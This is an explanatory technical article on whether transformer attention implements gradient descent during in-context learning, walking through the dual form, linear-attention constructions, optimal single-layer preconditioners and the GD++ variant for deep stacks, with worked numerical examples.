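# Does attention perform gradient descent? Evidence from single layers, deep stacks and language models

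## How attention to examples can be read as a change of weights

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task from examples in its input, with no change to its stored weights, the numbers set during training. Training sets them by gradient descent, which measures the model's error with a loss function, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Since about 2022, a number of researchers have proposed that when a transformer (the type of network behind most current language models) attends to the examples in its prompt, the effect on its output is the same as if gradient descent on those examples had changed its weights.

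The proposal starts from a few lines of algebra that essentially date back to the 1960s. The algebra is correct, but that doesn't settle how much it implies about real language models.

### A prompt, and what the network does with it

This short prompt for in-context learning follows a format that *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) uses for classification tasks: "Sentence: A waste of two hours. Sentiment: negative. Sentence: I laughed all the way through. Sentiment: positive. Sentence: The ending is superb. Sentiment:". A capable model continues with "positive". Removing the two solved examples leaves the model exactly as it was before it saw them.

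Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, studied this ability in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. They typically put 10 to 100 examples in the prompt. GPT-3 answered 64.3% of a set of trivia questions correctly when given only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. In a footnote, they left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or only recognises one from its training; the gradient-descent explanation assumes that it learns.

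A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all the layers below. The layers come in blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP, a feed-forward part that applies two linear maps with a simple nonlinear function between them. The MLP works on each token separately, so the solved examples can influence the answer to the unsolved one only through attention.

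*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the standard design, in which three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query q, a key k and a value v. To update a token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token it may attend to. In a model that generates text, a mask hides all later tokens. The softmax then exponentiates these scores and divides each exponential by their sum, giving positive weights that sum to one. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. The standard design also shrinks the scores by a constant before the softmax and runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel.

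Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the dot products as they are:

output = Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢᵀq)

Here kᵢᵀq is a single number, the dot product of key i with the query.

### One step of gradient descent

Now put transformers aside and consider a linear model that predicts a target y from an input x by multiplying x with a weight matrix W. Its squared-error loss on N examples is

L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

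and one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

The bracket holds the prediction minus the target. Flip its sign, fold in the step size, and call the result the error signal of example i: eᵢ = (η/N)(yᵢ − Wxᵢ). The weight change becomes

ΔW = Σᵢ eᵢxᵢᵀ

Each term is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of eᵢ times the b-th number of xᵢ. So the weight change is a sum of outer products of error signals and inputs.

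Squared error is the simplest case. For any differentiable loss, the gradient for a linear layer's weights is the outer product of the loss gradient at the layer's output with the layer's input. The error signal is then minus the learning rate times that output gradient.

### The dual form

Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoèr (1964), in *Theoretical foundation of potential functions method in pattern recognition*, proved that the perceptron, an early trainable classifier, is a special case of their method of potential functions. In modern terms, a perceptron can classify a new input in two equivalent ways, by applying its weights or by comparing the input with its stored training examples. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, trace the following result to that work and restate it for whole weight matrices in terms of keys and values.

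Start a linear layer at weights W₀ and train it by gradient descent on T inputs. Its weights end up as

W = W₀ + Σₜ eₜxₜᵀ

Apply the layer to a new input x:

Wx = W₀x + (Σₜ eₜxₜᵀ) x

Move the bracket, which matrix multiplication allows:

Wx = W₀x + Σₜ eₜ (xₜᵀx)

The last sum is linear attention, with the training inputs as keys, their error signals as values, and the new input as the query. A linear layer trained by gradient descent therefore equals its starting weights plus linear attention over its training examples, an identity called the dual form.

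A small case shows both sides at work. Let the starting weights be zero, with η = 1 and two examples: the input (1, 0) has target 2, and the input (1, 1) has target 3. The error signals are half the targets, 1 and 1.5, so the gradient step produces the weights 1·(1, 0) + 1.5·(1, 1) = (2.5, 1.5). For the new input (1, 2) these weights predict 2.5 + 3 = 5.5. Attention gets there without ever forming the weights. The new input's dot products with the two stored inputs are 1 and 3, and 1·1 + 3·1.5 = 5.5. (The weights that fit both examples exactly are (2, 1), and they would predict 4. One step of gradient descent is only one step.)

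The identity is exact, and Irie and colleagues point out that it holds for every linear layer inside a deep network, however long the training, provided each error signal is the one that arose at its own step. An input x at right angles to every training input gets the output W₀x, as if the layer had never been trained. A layer in this form has to store its entire training history, so few people would want to run a network this way.

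### The same identity backwards

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, move the bracket in the other direction. They begin with attention and end with a matrix:

Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢᵀq) = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

The matrix on the right depends on the context but not on the query. Schlag and colleagues identify it with the "fast weights" that Schmidhuber described in the early 1990s. In his design, one network, whose slow weights stay fixed after training, updates the quickly changing weights of another.

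Next, split the prompt into the solved examples and the rest. The rest contributes a matrix W₀ = Σ vkᵀ over its own tokens, and the examples contribute ΔW = Σ vkᵀ over theirs. The output of the attention head is

(W₀ + ΔW) q

Without the examples, the output would be W₀q. Attending to the examples thus has the same effect on this output as adding ΔW to W₀. This ΔW is called an implicit weight update, and an ordinary transformer never computes or stores it. Dai and colleagues apply this reading to GPT models, where they call the values "meta-gradients" by analogy with error signals.

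The head computes W₀ from the rest of the prompt each time, so W₀ is not one of the model's stored weight matrices. W₀ is fully separate from the contribution of the solved examples only in the lowest layer. In higher layers, the tokens of the unsolved example have already attended to the solved ones, so their keys, values and queries differ from what they would have been without the solved examples, and "the weights before the examples" no longer has an obvious meaning.

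### What the algebra leaves open

That derivation holds whatever the keys and values contain, even in an untrained network with random weights. Gradient descent on a linear layer produces a sum of outer products, but such a sum can also arise in other ways. It is a gradient descent update only if the values are error signals, meaning that each vᵢ equals minus a step size times the gradient of some loss at the layer's output. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) makes this substitution to turn an outer-product memory into ordinary gradient descent. In a language model, an attention layer's values come from its learned value matrix, and nothing guarantees that they are error signals.

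The condition that an update be a gradient step on "some loss" is too easy to meet. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) derives a loss that always works. For a memory matrix S, a gradient step on −⟨Sk, v⟩, the negative dot product of the retrieved vector and the value, adds vkᵀ. Song and Chen (2026), in *One Token, Many Lessons*, use squared error instead, describing linear attention as a single gradient step, starting from zero, on the squared error of predicting the values from the keys. *Test-time regression* (2025) extends this view to a family of sequence layers that includes softmax attention, and uses it to design new ones.

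We can therefore always describe linear attention as a gradient step on some loss. The interesting claim is that this loss measures error on the *task*. For the film reviews above, it would measure how badly some model labels the example sentences. A loss whose targets are just the value vectors may have nothing to do with sentiment. We need empirical evidence, beyond the algebra, to determine which loss a trained network's keys and values correspond to.

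The starting point also matters. From zero weights, the error signals are the targets up to a constant, so a layer could use the labels as values. From any other starting point, the error also contains the current prediction, and plain linear attention has no term for that. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) explains the difference by the objective, since squared error gives an update with a residual in it, while the dot-product loss gives a purely additive one. Schlag and colleagues supply the missing term with a layer that uses the delta rule, which retrieves the memory's current value for a key and then writes only the difference from the new value. If the same pair is written twice, with a key of length one and at full strength, the additive rule stores the value at double size, while the delta rule changes nothing the second time. A stack of ordinary linear attention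 layers can therefore carry out several steps of gradient descent only if something else in the network updates the errors between layers.

Language models generally keep the softmax. It divides by a total that depends on the query, so no single matrix reproduces the layer for all queries at once. *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution* (Jiao, Gao and colleagues, 2024) builds on the duality and lists linear attention among the duality's major assumptions, together with the limited analysis of MLP layers.

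### Three claims that often travel together

"Transformers do in-context learning by gradient descent" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often quoted in support of another.

The weakest claim is that a transformer *can represent* gradient descent, meaning that some set of weights makes its forward pass carry out a gradient descent step. Writing down such weights proves the claim, and *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) does this for a single linear attention layer. This doesn't show that training finds those weights, since the architecture can express a great deal that training never finds.

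A stronger claim is that *training on regression tasks produces* gradient descent. To test this, researchers train a transformer from scratch on prompts of input-target pairs from randomly drawn functions, then check whether the trained network behaves like gradient descent on those pairs. The training directly optimizes in-context learning, and the test tasks usually come from the same family as the training tasks.

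Most people care mainly about the claim that attention performs gradient descent in *language models pretrained on text*. These models learn to predict the next word of ordinary documents, and their in-context learning is a by-product of that training.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, rightly insist on keeping these separate. They formulate the claim about language models in a very demanding way, covering any weights that result from pretraining and any well-defined task, so one good counterexample would refute it. A weaker claim, that gradient descent is a better description than the alternatives of how some pretrained models handle some tasks, would survive that counterexample and still be worth knowing. Von Oswald and colleagues were fairly cautious, conjecturing that language models use similar mechanisms but expecting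 their results on linear attention to explain only a limited part of the process.

The term "gradient descent" also covers two different hypotheses about which weights change. In the regression work, the weights belong to a small linear model that the transformer simulates on its activations, while in the dual-form reading of GPT models, they belong to the attention head itself.

### What there is to compare

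To test these claims, researchers have to compare a transformer that has examples in its context with a model whose weights gradient descent has actually changed, and choose something to measure in both.

Comparing two methods by their predictions is the obvious choice but the least informative, because any two competent methods give mostly the same answers on an easy task. We learn more by comparing their sensitivities. The sensitivity is the derivative of the prediction with respect to the query input, which measures how the prediction would change if the query changed slightly. For a linear model without a constant term, this derivative is the weight matrix, so two such models with equal sensitivities agree on every query. Even then, as von Oswald and colleagues note, the algorithms that produced the two models could differ.

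Layer outputs, and the attention weights used to compute them, can be compared partway up the network, which matters when there is more than one layer. The usual measure of alignment is the cosine, which ignores the vectors' lengths and is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Random vectors with thousands of entries nearly always have a cosine close to 0, so a small positive value is hard to interpret without knowing the cosine for an unrelated update.

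The last comparison is between the weight changes themselves, explicit in fine-tuning and implicit in attention. They are hard to compare directly because the implicit change is not unique. A single query determines only what ΔW does to that query, and infinitely many matrices have the same effect on it. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025), every token position also has its own implicit update, whereas fine-tuning makes one change for all positions.

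## One linear attention layer trained on regression

The simplest test of whether training on regression produces gradient descent uses a network consisting of a single linear attention layer. Von Oswald and colleagues constructed weights that make such a layer perform exactly one gradient step. They then trained another layer from small random weights, and the two layers matched almost perfectly. Theorems from the following year explain the match and make it look less surprising.

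### The construction

Each solved example becomes one token, formed by writing the target after the input: e = (x, y). The unsolved example has the same format, with a placeholder where its target would be. The layer's matrices, in block form, are

W_K = W_Q = [I 0; 0 0]

W_V = [0 0; W₀ −I]

P = (η/N) I

The semicolon separates the upper blocks, which produce the input part of a token, from the lower blocks, which produce the target part. W₀ holds the starting weights of the linear model, η is the learning rate, N is the number of examples and I is an identity matrix.

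The key and query matrices keep the input and erase the target, so the dot product of key i with the query of token j is simply xᵢᵀxⱼ. The value matrix turns example i into (0, W₀xᵢ − yᵢ), the prediction minus the target. P is the projection matrix, which attention layers apply to the weighted sum of values, and here it only rescales. The layer therefore adds to token j

(0, (η/N) Σᵢ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀxⱼ) = (0, −ΔWxⱼ)

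where ΔW is the weight change from one step of gradient descent. The input part of the token stays the same, and the target changes from yⱼ to yⱼ − ΔWxⱼ.

Gradient descent is supposed to change weights, and this layer changes targets. The two are equivalent as far as the error is concerned:

(W₀ + ΔW)xⱼ − yⱼ = W₀xⱼ − (yⱼ − ΔWxⱼ)

The left side is the error of the new weights on the old target, and the right side is the error of the old weights on the new target. A forward pass can rewrite the tokens but not the stored weights. The rewritten tokens carry the updated errors to the next layer, which also gives plain linear attention what it seemed to lack for taking several steps.

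For the unsolved example, the placeholder is −W₀x. The layer turns it into −(W₀ + ΔW)x, and flipping the sign gives the updated model's prediction. If the starting weights are zero, as in all of von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, the placeholder is 0.

### The same prediction computed twice

Take two examples: the input (1, 0) with target 2, and the input (0, 1) with target −1. Start from zero weights with η = 1. With N = 2, the gradient step gives

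ΔW = ½ [2·(1, 0) + (−1)·(0, 1)] = (1, −0.5)

For the query (1, 1), the new weights predict 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Attention can do the same calculation. The two examples are the tokens (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, −1), and the query's token is (1, 1, 0). The examples' keys are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and each has a dot product of 1 with the query vector (1, 1, 0). Their values are (0, 0, −2) and (0, 0, 1). The weighted sum of the values is (0, 0, −1), and the projection matrix halves it to (0, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the query's token gives (1, 1, −0.5), and flipping the sign of the last entry gives 0.5.

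The layer updates the two solved examples as well, to (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −0.5). Their new targets are exactly what the weights (1, −0.5) still get wrong: 2 − 1 = 1 and −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. (The weights that fit both examples are (2, −1), so this step went half of the way. A learning rate of 2 would have gone all the way, but only because these two inputs have length one and are at right angles.)

### The experiment

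A linear attention layer that can perform a step of gradient descent may not learn to do so in training. To test whether it does, von Oswald and colleagues trained a layer on randomly generated regression tasks. For each task, they drew a weight vector from a standard normal distribution and ten inputs of dimension ten, with every entry uniform between −1 and 1. The targets had no noise, and the query came from the same distribution as the inputs. Each training step used a new batch of tasks and adjusted the attention weights to reduce the squared error on the query.

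Ordinary training changes the attention weights slowly, over thousands of tasks. The gradient descent that the researchers were looking for is a separate process that would happen within one forward pass, on the ten examples of one task.

The comparison model was a linear model that takes one gradient step from zero weights. Its performance depends heavily on the learning rate, so von Oswald and colleagues tried different values (a line search) and kept the one with the lowest average loss over 10,000 tasks. They ran both models on 10,000 validation tasks and repeated the training with five random seeds.

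Besides the loss, they recorded the distance between the two models' predictions, and the cosine similarity and distance between their sensitivities to the query, which here are the models' weight vectors. The worked example shows why one measure isn't enough. Learning rates of 1 and 2 give the weights (1, −0.5) and (2, −1). Both predict 0 for the input (1, 2), and their cosine similarity is 1. Only the distance between the weights, about 1.1, shows that the learning rates differ.

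By the end of training, the losses were the same, the cosine was close to 1 and both distances were small. The agreement held over a wide range of hyperparameters.

Similar models don't prove that the algorithms are the same, so von Oswald and colleagues also compared the attention weights directly. Only two matrix products affect the layer's output, PW_V and W_KᵀW_Q, and multiplying one by a constant while dividing the other by it leaves the output unchanged. After correcting for this scale, they averaged the trained products with the constructed ones. Averaging the weights of two networks that work in different ways usually produces a network that performs badly, but this averaged layer had the same loss as the trained and constructed layers. The match was also visible in plots of the matrices.

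To test whether the layer had learned a general rule, the researchers changed the data. They widened or narrowed the range of the inputs, scaled the weight vectors that generate the targets, and drew inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions that were absent from the layer's training. The trained layer's loss stayed close to that of gradient descent in all these tests, even where both losses were high. On larger inputs the loss surface curves more steeply, so a learning rate tuned for the range from −1 to 1 overshoots.

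They also applied the trained layer repeatedly, although it had been trained for only a single application. A rule for improving a fit should keep improving it when used again. With unscaled updates, both the layer and gradient descent quickly diverged. When every update was multiplied by 0.75, both reduced the loss steadily over 50 applications. Gradient descent was slightly more robust to the choice of multiplier.

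### What one layer can compute

How many other things could the layer have learned? Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, point out that only part of its weights can affect the prediction: the last row of PW_V, and all but the last column of W_KᵀW_Q. Call the row's entries a (a vector) and b (a number), and split the columns into a square matrix M and one further row mᵀ. Up to sign, every such layer predicts

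ŷ = Σᵢ (aᵀxᵢ + byᵢ)(xᵢᵀMx + yᵢmᵀx)

For ten-dimensional inputs, that leaves 121 numbers to learn during training. Multiplying out the brackets gives some terms that contain yᵢ once and others that contain it squared or not at all.

In the training tasks, a weight vector w and its opposite −w are equally likely. Swapping them flips the sign of every target and of the correct answer. A term with no target in it, or with a squared one, stays the same, so on average it has no correlation with the correct answer and can only add error. The terms that are left combine into

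ŷ = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀAx, with A = bM + amᵀ

If A is a multiple of the identity, this is one step of gradient descent from zero weights. For other matrices it is one step of preconditioned gradient descent, in which a matrix rescales the gradient. Once training has removed the useless terms, the layer must therefore take a preconditioned gradient step, and only the matrix is left to determine. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) similarly describes the simplified layer as a model that is linear in one matrix of features, with one matrix of weights to learn.

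Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, worked out the best matrix. They assume noiseless targets, task weights from a standard normal distribution, and inputs from a normal distribution with mean zero and any covariance. In a direction where the inputs have variance λᵢ, the best single layer multiplies the gradient by

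1 / [((n+1)/n) λᵢ + (1/n) Σₖ λₖ]

where n is the number of examples and the sum runs over all directions.

Suppose the inputs have variance 4 in one direction and 1 in another. Even with endless examples, an ordinary gradient step from zero exaggerates the weight in the first direction fourfold relative to the other, and no single learning rate can correct this. As the number of examples n grows, the formula's step sizes for the two directions approach 1/4 and 1, which is the correction needed. With only two examples, they are about 0.12 and 0.25. These steps are much smaller and closer in size because two examples give a poor estimate of the gradient one would get from many.

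When all directions have the same variance, the matrix reduces to a single learning rate. For variance 1 it is n/(n + d + 1), where d is the dimension. With ten examples in ten dimensions, the rate is 10/21, or about 0.48, and the best possible layer has an expected squared error 11/21 as large as that of always answering zero. Ordinary least squares, which finds the weights with the smallest squared error on the examples, would recover the true weights exactly from the same ten noiseless examples. The theorem doesn't strictly cover von Oswald and colleagues' experiment, whose inputs were uniform, but the same calculation for uniform inputs also gives about half the error of always answering zero.

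Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved a similar result for noisy targets. There the ideal predictor is ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights. Ridge regression inverts a matrix computed from the inputs in the prompt, which a single linear attention layer can't do because it can only multiply and add. The best layer's preconditioner is a fixed matrix, learned from the training distribution and stored in the weights, so it is the same for every prompt. Only the sum of yᵢxᵢ is computed from the prompt's examples.

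### Whether training reaches the optimum

A theorem about the best weights doesn't guarantee that training finds them. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) notes that Ahn and colleagues characterised the optimum without proving convergence, while Zhang and colleagues proved convergence.

The layer multiplies its weights together, so the loss is not convex and training could in principle get stuck. Zhang and colleagues show that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, reaches a global minimum of the average loss over infinitely many tasks. The preconditioner at that minimum is the same one that Ahn and colleagues found.

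Zhang and colleagues' proof assumes a special starting point. The initial weights must be small enough, the two weight matrices must start at balanced sizes, and the vectors a and m must start at exactly zero. The proof shows that a and m then stay at zero, so the useless terms never appear and training only has to find the right matrix. Zhang and colleagues leave other starting points to future work. The experiment is stronger evidence than the theorem on this point, since von Oswald and colleagues started every weight from a small random value and their layers still ended up at the construction.

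For some random seeds, the training loss stayed flat for a long time and then fell suddenly to the level of gradient descent. Near-zero starting weights probably contribute to this, because the prediction is a product of weights, and when all of them are tiny, changing any one has almost no effect. Adding a second attention head removed the instability. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, found that in-context learning can appear abruptly or improve progressively, depending on whether the key and query weights form one merged matrix or two separate ones. The convergence proof of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett uses the merged form, while real transformers keep the key and query matrices separate.

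### What happens when the data change

Since the trained layer has such a simple formula, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett could calculate how it behaves on data unlike its training data.

Changing the task after training does little harm to the layer's predictions. The new weight vector can be very unlikely under the training distribution, and the targets can be noisy or nonlinear. If the prompts in training and testing are long enough, the layer still comes close to the best linear predictor for the new task. The query can also come from a different distribution than the examples, provided there are many examples. With few examples, the layer can fail, and it predicts zero for a query orthogonal to all of them.

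A change in the distribution of the example inputs is much worse. If those inputs are multiplied by c and the true weights stay the same, the prediction for a given query becomes c² times as large. In the worked example, doubling the inputs to (2, 0) and (0, 2) also doubles the targets to 4 and −2, and the gradient step then gives the weights (4, −2) instead of (1, −0.5). The prediction for (1, 1) rises from 0.5 to 2, although the correct answer, which least squares would give, is 1 in both cases. This failure rules out least squares as the layer's algorithm but matches one gradient step with a fixed learning rate, which fails in the same way.

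Training on varied inputs doesn't solve this problem. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett let the variances of the inputs differ from prompt to prompt and proved that training still finds the best layer, but that layer has one fixed preconditioner, which can't suit every prompt. When each variance is drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the layer's answers average a third of the correct value, even with unlimited examples. Larger nonlinear transformers did better in their experiments.

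The length of the training prompts also has a lasting effect on the layer's predictions. A layer trained on prompts of ten examples in ten dimensions, with all variances equal to 1, has a learning rate of 10/21. That rate stays the same when the layer is given a million examples, so it predicts about 48% of the correct value. Someone running gradient descent on a computer could get closer by taking more steps. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett bound the excess error by the sum of two terms, one that shrinks as 1/M with the test length M and one that shrinks as 1/N² with the training length N. Longer test prompts do not reduce the second term.

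### A non-zero mean, and the softmax

The theorems assume that task weights average to zero. If most tasks had weights close to (2, −1), a sensible learner would start from (2, −1) and use the examples for small corrections. The construction allows for this through W₀, but then the query's placeholder has to be −W₀x. With a placeholder of 0, the layer can't represent that starting point. *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* (Zhang, Wu and Bartlett) shows that linear attention alone then has an error it can't eliminate, and that adding a linear MLP brings the block close to the best possible predictor. That block corresponds to one gradient step from a learned starting point.

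Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*, also object that earlier work established the match mainly for zero-mean tasks and zero starting weights. They give the layer a trainable initial guess for the query, which restores the match when the mean is not zero. So the failure seems to come from where the gradient step starts, and it is fairly easy to fix.

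Putting the softmax back has a larger effect. Von Oswald and colleagues found that one layer with a single softmax head couldn't match the loss of a gradient step, and its alignment with gradient descent was clearly worse. They explain this with the approximation exp(s) ≈ 1 + s for small scores s. The s term gives linear attention, but the 1 adds every value to the output regardless of the query. A second head can subtract this constant, and when they trained a layer with two heads, the unwanted parts of the heads' key-query matrices nearly cancelled. Performance and alignment improved a lot, though the layer still had trouble reaching the loss of gradient descent.

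The softmax seems to be less of an obstacle when prompts are very long. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) proves that, with suitable weights, the output of one softmax head converges to the direction of a gradient step from zero as the context grows. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) extends a convergence guarantee for training from a linear layer on infinitely long prompts to a softmax layer on long finite ones by comparing the two. Neither result explains what a softmax layer does with a short prompt, such as one with ten examples.

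### How surprising is the match?

It is not very surprising that the trained layer matched gradient descent in von Oswald and colleagues' experiment, given what the layer can express. The tasks are symmetric under a change of sign, so the only useful thing the layer can compute is a preconditioned gradient step. The input distribution also stays the same when two coordinates are swapped or one changes sign, so the best preconditioning matrix should treat all directions alike. Only the learning rate is then left to choose. Training tuned it for the attention layer and line search tuned it for the comparison model, on the same kind of tasks and with the same loss, so we would expect the two values to agree.

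The clearest evidence that the architecture is responsible comes from Mahankali and colleagues, who kept the standard normal inputs but replaced the linear targets with nonlinear ones, such as the outputs of randomly weighted neural networks of any depth. The best layer still performs one step of gradient descent on *linear* regression, possibly with a different learning rate. Their result requires only that rotating the inputs or flipping the sign of the function leaves the family of target functions unchanged. They suggest the likely reason is the layer's limited form, which can't use any richer structure in the targets.

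Von Oswald and colleagues also trained the layer on a fixed set of tasks instead of fresh ones. With 128 tasks it failed to align with gradient descent, and with several thousand it aligned almost perfectly. They took this as a sign of how strongly the layer favours gradient descent. The results are also about what one would expect from fitting 121 coefficients, because 128 tasks provide barely one data point per coefficient and the layer overfits.

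These limits don't invalidate the result. The experiment was the first to show that ordinary training from random weights discards the useless terms and arrives at the construction, and it compares weights, which is far more direct than comparing predictions. But the experiment is weak evidence about networks that could have learned something else, and Shen and colleagues doubt that the weights of real language models resemble this construction at all.

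A single step from zero also can't distinguish gradient descent from kernel smoothing, a statistical method from the 1960s that involves no descent on any loss. After one step, the layer's prediction is, up to the learning rate, a sum of the stored targets, each multiplied by how similar its input is to the query. Von Oswald and colleagues note that this also describes kernel smoothing. The two methods differ only from the second step, when gradient descent responds to the errors remaining after the first, and a second step takes at least two layers.

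## Several attention layers, each compared with a step of gradient descent

A second step of gradient descent starts from the errors the first step leaves. The layer that von Oswald and colleagues constructed already provides those errors, because it replaces each example's target with the part that the new weights still get wrong. A second layer with the same matrices therefore takes the second step, and K layers take K steps. Trained stacks of linear attention layers, however, do better than the same number of steps of plain gradient descent, so they must be doing something other than those steps or in addition to them.

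### From one step to K steps

Suppose the input (1, 0) has target 2, the input (1, 1) has target 3, the starting weights are zero and η = 1. One step of gradient descent gives the weights (2.5, 1.5), which predict 5.5 for the query (1, 2). The weights that fit both examples exactly would predict 4. The first layer writes −5.5 into the query's token and changes the two targets to 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and 3 − 4 = −1, which are both negative because the first step overshot.

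The second layer does the same calculation with the new targets. The inputs haven't changed, so their dot products with the query are still 1 and 3. The values are the new targets with their signs flipped, 0.5 and 1. Their weighted sum is 0.5·1 + 1·3 = 3.5, which the projection matrix halves to 1.75, so the query's entry goes from −5.5 to −3.75 and the prediction is now 3.75. Two gradient steps taken directly on the weights give (1.75, 1), which also predict 3.75. Kernel smoothing matches gradient descent after one step but doesn't make this second correction, so its prediction would have stayed at 5.5.

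The prediction comes from the last layer alone. Each layer adds its change to the query's entry, so after K layers, with zero starting weights, the entry with its sign flipped is

ŷ = (ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ + … + ΔW_K) x

Adding layers brings the prediction to 4, but slowly, because for these two examples the loss curves about seven times as steeply in one direction as in the other. With a learning rate of 1, each step overshoots by about 31% in the steep direction and removes only about 19% of the error in the flat one. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is the condition number, and the larger it is, the more steps plain gradient descent needs.

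### Trained stacks do better than gradient descent

Von Oswald and colleagues trained stacks of linear attention layers on the same noiseless regression tasks as their single layer. They began with a looped model, which applies one layer twice with the same weights, and compared it with two steps of gradient descent at a tuned learning rate. They then trained five layers with separate weights and compared them with five steps.

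Early in training, both networks' sensitivities to the query aligned well with those of the gradient descent model. The alignment fell as training continued and the networks reached a lower loss than gradient descent. If the researchers had stopped training early, they could have reported a good match with plain gradient descent.

A single layer cannot improve in this way, because one preconditioned gradient step is the best it can do. With two layers, the first can prepare the data for the second.

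### GD++

Von Oswald and colleagues describe the trained stacks with a variant of gradient descent that they call GD++. Besides taking a gradient step, every layer multiplies all the inputs, including the query, by the matrix

I − γXXᵀ

where X holds the example inputs as columns and γ is a small number. One attention head can do both jobs at once. The construction for plain gradient descent leaves the input part of each token alone. GD++ puts an identity matrix in the upper left block of the value matrix and −γ in the matching block of the projection matrix, so the layer also adds −γXXᵀx to each input x.

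To see why this helps, look at the curvatures of the loss, which are the eigenvalues of XXᵀ up to a constant factor. In a direction with curvature λ, the new matrix shrinks the inputs by the factor 1 − γλ. Curvature depends on the square of the inputs, so it becomes

λ(1 − γλ)²

With γ = 0.5, a curvature of 1 becomes 1 · 0.5² = 0.25, and a curvature of 0.25 becomes 0.25 · 0.875² ≈ 0.19. The condition number falls from 4 to about 1.3. At the original curvatures, a gradient step with the best single learning rate leaves 60% of the error in each direction. At the new ones it leaves about 13%. (The best learning rate also rises, from 1.6 to about 4.5, because both curvatures are now small.)

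If γ is so large that a direction's curvature equals 1/γ, that direction vanishes from the inputs, and later layers cannot reduce the error in it any further. The trained networks learned values of γ small enough to avoid this. On tasks with 25 examples, the curvatures ranged from 0.097 to 7.7 over 10,000 tasks, and the looped two-layer model learned γ = 0.099, so 1/γ was about 10. With this γ, applying the formula to the whole range reduces the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest from about 80 to about 16. With 100 examples per task, the curvatures are larger, and the learned γ was smaller, at 0.029.

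GD++ computes XXᵀ from the prompt, so it can adapt to the examples there, whereas a single layer's preconditioner is fixed. Von Oswald and colleagues note that GD++ resembles a heavily truncated series for the inverse of XXᵀ, which is used to solve least squares.

Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, later proved that GD++ with suitable settings is a second-order method, meaning that it converges like Newton's method. The number of steps it needs grows with the logarithm of the condition number, plus log log(1/ε) for an accuracy of ε. Once such a method is close to the answer, each step roughly doubles the number of correct digits, while plain gradient descent adds about the same number of digits every time. The speed comes from repetition. Every layer applies a cubic formula to the curvatures that the previous layer left,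 so a few layers amount to a polynomial of very high degree. (Full transformers converge at a similar rate, according to *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023).)

### Does a fitted variant count as gradient descent?

The looped two-layer model matched GD++ almost perfectly in its loss, sensitivities and behaviour on rescaled data. GD++ had only two fitted parameters, η and γ. The weights matched as well. After a correction for scale, averaging the trained matrices with the constructed ones gave a network that still worked. The same held for a model that looped one layer ten times.

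For five separate layers, the comparison model needed a separate η and γ for each step, 10 extra parameters in all. Only nine of these can affect the prediction, because no later layer uses the inputs after the last γ is applied. With these parameters, the sensitivities again agreed almost perfectly, but averaging the weights now raised the loss, except for some random seeds.

Ten fitted numbers don't give GD++ enough freedom to match just any transformer. Five such layers have about 1,200 effective weights, far more than the ten numbers used to describe them. Von Oswald and colleagues also chose η and γ to make GD++ good at the regression tasks, not to match the transformer.

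More seriously, the five-layer network's loss was close to zero. On noiseless tasks, any two models with almost no error have almost exactly the true weights, so their sensitivities must agree, whatever algorithms they use. A high cosine between those sensitivities is therefore weak evidence that the models use the same algorithm.

Data from outside the training range is a better test because both models make errors there, and those errors can differ. The five-layer network still behaved much like GD++ on moderately rescaled data, but the match got worse far from the training range. The researchers clipped all token values in both models to between −10 and 10 to keep training stable, and this limits how much the two models can differ.

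The algorithms may still be the same even though the averaging failed, because one layer in a deep stack can double a quantity and the next can halve it without changing the output. The researchers corrected only for the simplest of these rescalings and left better corrections to future work. A twelve-layer network with MLPs and four heads per layer also closely resembled GD++, but they only hypothesize that larger models behave similarly.

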